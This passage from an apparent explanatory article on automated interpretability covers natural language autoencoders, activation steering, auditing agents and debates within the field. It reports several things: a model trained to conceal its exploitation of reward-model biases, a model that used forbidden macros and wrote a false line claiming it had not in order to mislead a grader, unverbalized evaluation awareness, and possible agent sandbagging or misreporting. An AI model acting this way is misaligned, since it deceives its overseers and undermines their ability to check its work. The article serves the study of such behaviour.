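Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained both models on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the preceding text, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

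This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information must lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements are a bigger problem. The verbalizer often invents details, and how often it does so stayed roughly constant during training. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The team could check these statements against the text, but it had no such check for statements about what the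 model was "thinking", which interest an auditor most.

An NLA can also supply a direction for steering without a counterfactual prompt. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results. They then changed the activation to

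$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

so that $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. The edit worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house". This could simply mean that the edit promotes the words it contains. A second experiment was more convincing. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers as the goal.

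The most useful results came from combining NLAs with other evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began. This led the team to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

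### Auditing agents with and without these descriptions

To test whether NLAs help an automated investigator, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes.

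The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search the model's training data, look at SAE features or read NLA descriptions. It succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd behaviors exploited errors in reward models.

| What the agent could search | Effect of adding NLAs | Effect of adding SAEs |
|---|---|---|
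| No training data | Some agents found the motive, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional study | No benefit, because searching was enough | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that referred to known biases of reward models. The SAE features revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

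Two choices by the researchers probably favoured the NLA. They trained it at the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, often produced references to individual biases but never to reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read, so the agent's success depended partly on a person having already found the right one. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. That change is reasonable, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

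A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", instead of describing it freely. Researchers train it on activations for which they know the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several from their NLAs and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. The oracles also confidently made up explanations. An oracle can build a plausible story around a leading question, so an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence.

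In contrast to the audit result, Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for describing activations did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The audit rewarded an agent for naming something the model was concealing, and a single revealing phrase could be enough. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what causes what, and much of the relevant information is already in the prompt. Activation descriptions seem more likely to help when the question is what the model represents and the answer is not apparent from the text.

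### Can the agent be trusted as a researcher?

An agent can make mistakes that no tool would prevent, and it can also misreport what it has done. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to the script saying it had not. NLA descriptions of its activations suggested that it expected a grader to check the work and meant the line to mislead that grader.

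The script shows that the line was false. The motive is less certain because the model wrote none of this reasoning down, and NLA descriptions can invent details.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the unwanted behaviour that Claude and other AI systems have shown. An agent doing interpretability research might similarly report that it had run a control experiment when it had not.

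Reduced effort by an agent would be harder to notice than a false statement, especially in a search for intervention targets. Anyone can check a claim that a head matters by rerunning the patch, but if the agent reports that it found nothing, the network may have no clear mechanism, the search may have been weak, or the agent may have stopped trying. A pipeline can include a few components with known effects to test whether the agent finds them. It can also give the same task with two different stated purposes and compare the agent's effort.

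Hidden tests work only if the agent does not recognise them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of its transcripts. They counted a transcript as aware if any description referred to a test or evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned its awareness in writing. The method also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, although both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. The measure can show that awareness is higher in one setting than another, but not how strongly the model suspects a test.

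A more ordinary failure could also corrupt an experiment: the agent could report the result it expected instead of the one it measured. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool disagreed. Evidence from inside the model suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. Claude happened to be right, but an interpretability agent that treated a surprising patching result the same way would misreport the experiment. Comparing every number in the final report with the experiment log would catch this.

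Reading the agent's written reasoning may become less effective as a safeguard. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes increase the need for tools that read activations, but they also make it riskier to let the same models develop those tools.

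### What researchers expect automation to achieve

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay arguing that neural networks may be easier to understand than most people think, and that automated research could make them understandable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and helped produce OpenAI's 2023 neuron labels. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while OpenAI and Goodfire were discussing a possible acquisition or partnership. Other researchers responded with praise and scepticism.

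Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching and works at Google DeepMind, had already become much less hopeful about full understanding. Wiblin, introducing an earlier interview, said Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead".

Nanda's team had also changed direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", tests that someone could fail. Arthur Conmy, the lead developer of ACDC, co-wrote the paper. The team does not rule out that more ambitious goals could succeed with time, and it does not want others to stop pursuing them.

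Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Without needing a complete account of the network, researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. For years its main aim was to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes and monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. The team also continues basic research, including on new ways to describe what a model is doing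 at different levels of detail.

These positions differ partly over what is holding the field back. If the main shortage is human labour, large numbers of cheap agents could change what is possible. Some evidence supports this. Generally more capable models did better on SAEScientist-Bench, and human experts gave Mechanist's experiments good scores. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested as interpretability agents.

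Other evidence suggests that the search lacks more than labour. Most of OpenAI's neuron labels were poor, HYVE often misdescribed components even in tiny networks, and an agent's success on a famous circuit may come from memory. The units being labelled may also be wrong. Nanda, Engels and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found it hard to tell what a lower reconstruction error meant for understanding. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. If features divide a network in the wrong places, faster labelling will produce more descriptions of the wrong units.

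Researchers also disagree about how much understanding safety requires. The NLA helped find the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies, even though it left at least a fifth of the variation in activations unexplained and its output often contained falsehoods. But researchers were looking for a cause because they had already noticed the replies, and they investigated Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its perfect score looked suspicious. Neither case shows that an incomplete tool would find a problem with no visible symptoms, where a complete account would be most valuable.

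One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection to the pragmatic approach, commenting that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their work would change the world. Nanda, Engels and colleagues allow exploratory projects but want researchers to tie each one to a test before it goes on too long. Their experience with SAEs supports this, because months of improving standard metrics taught them little about whether the features were useful.

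Fazl Barez's research agenda on automated interpretability, published from Oxford in January 2026, aims at auditing and control. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* cites it on a problem both camps share, which is that explanations may reflect only correlations and are still expensive to check. InterpAgent can test a feature's description for less than a cent with GPT-4o mini, while human experts needed more than two hours to check a single interpretability project. Cheaper agents will increase the number of explanations long before they reduce the time a person needs to check whether one is true.
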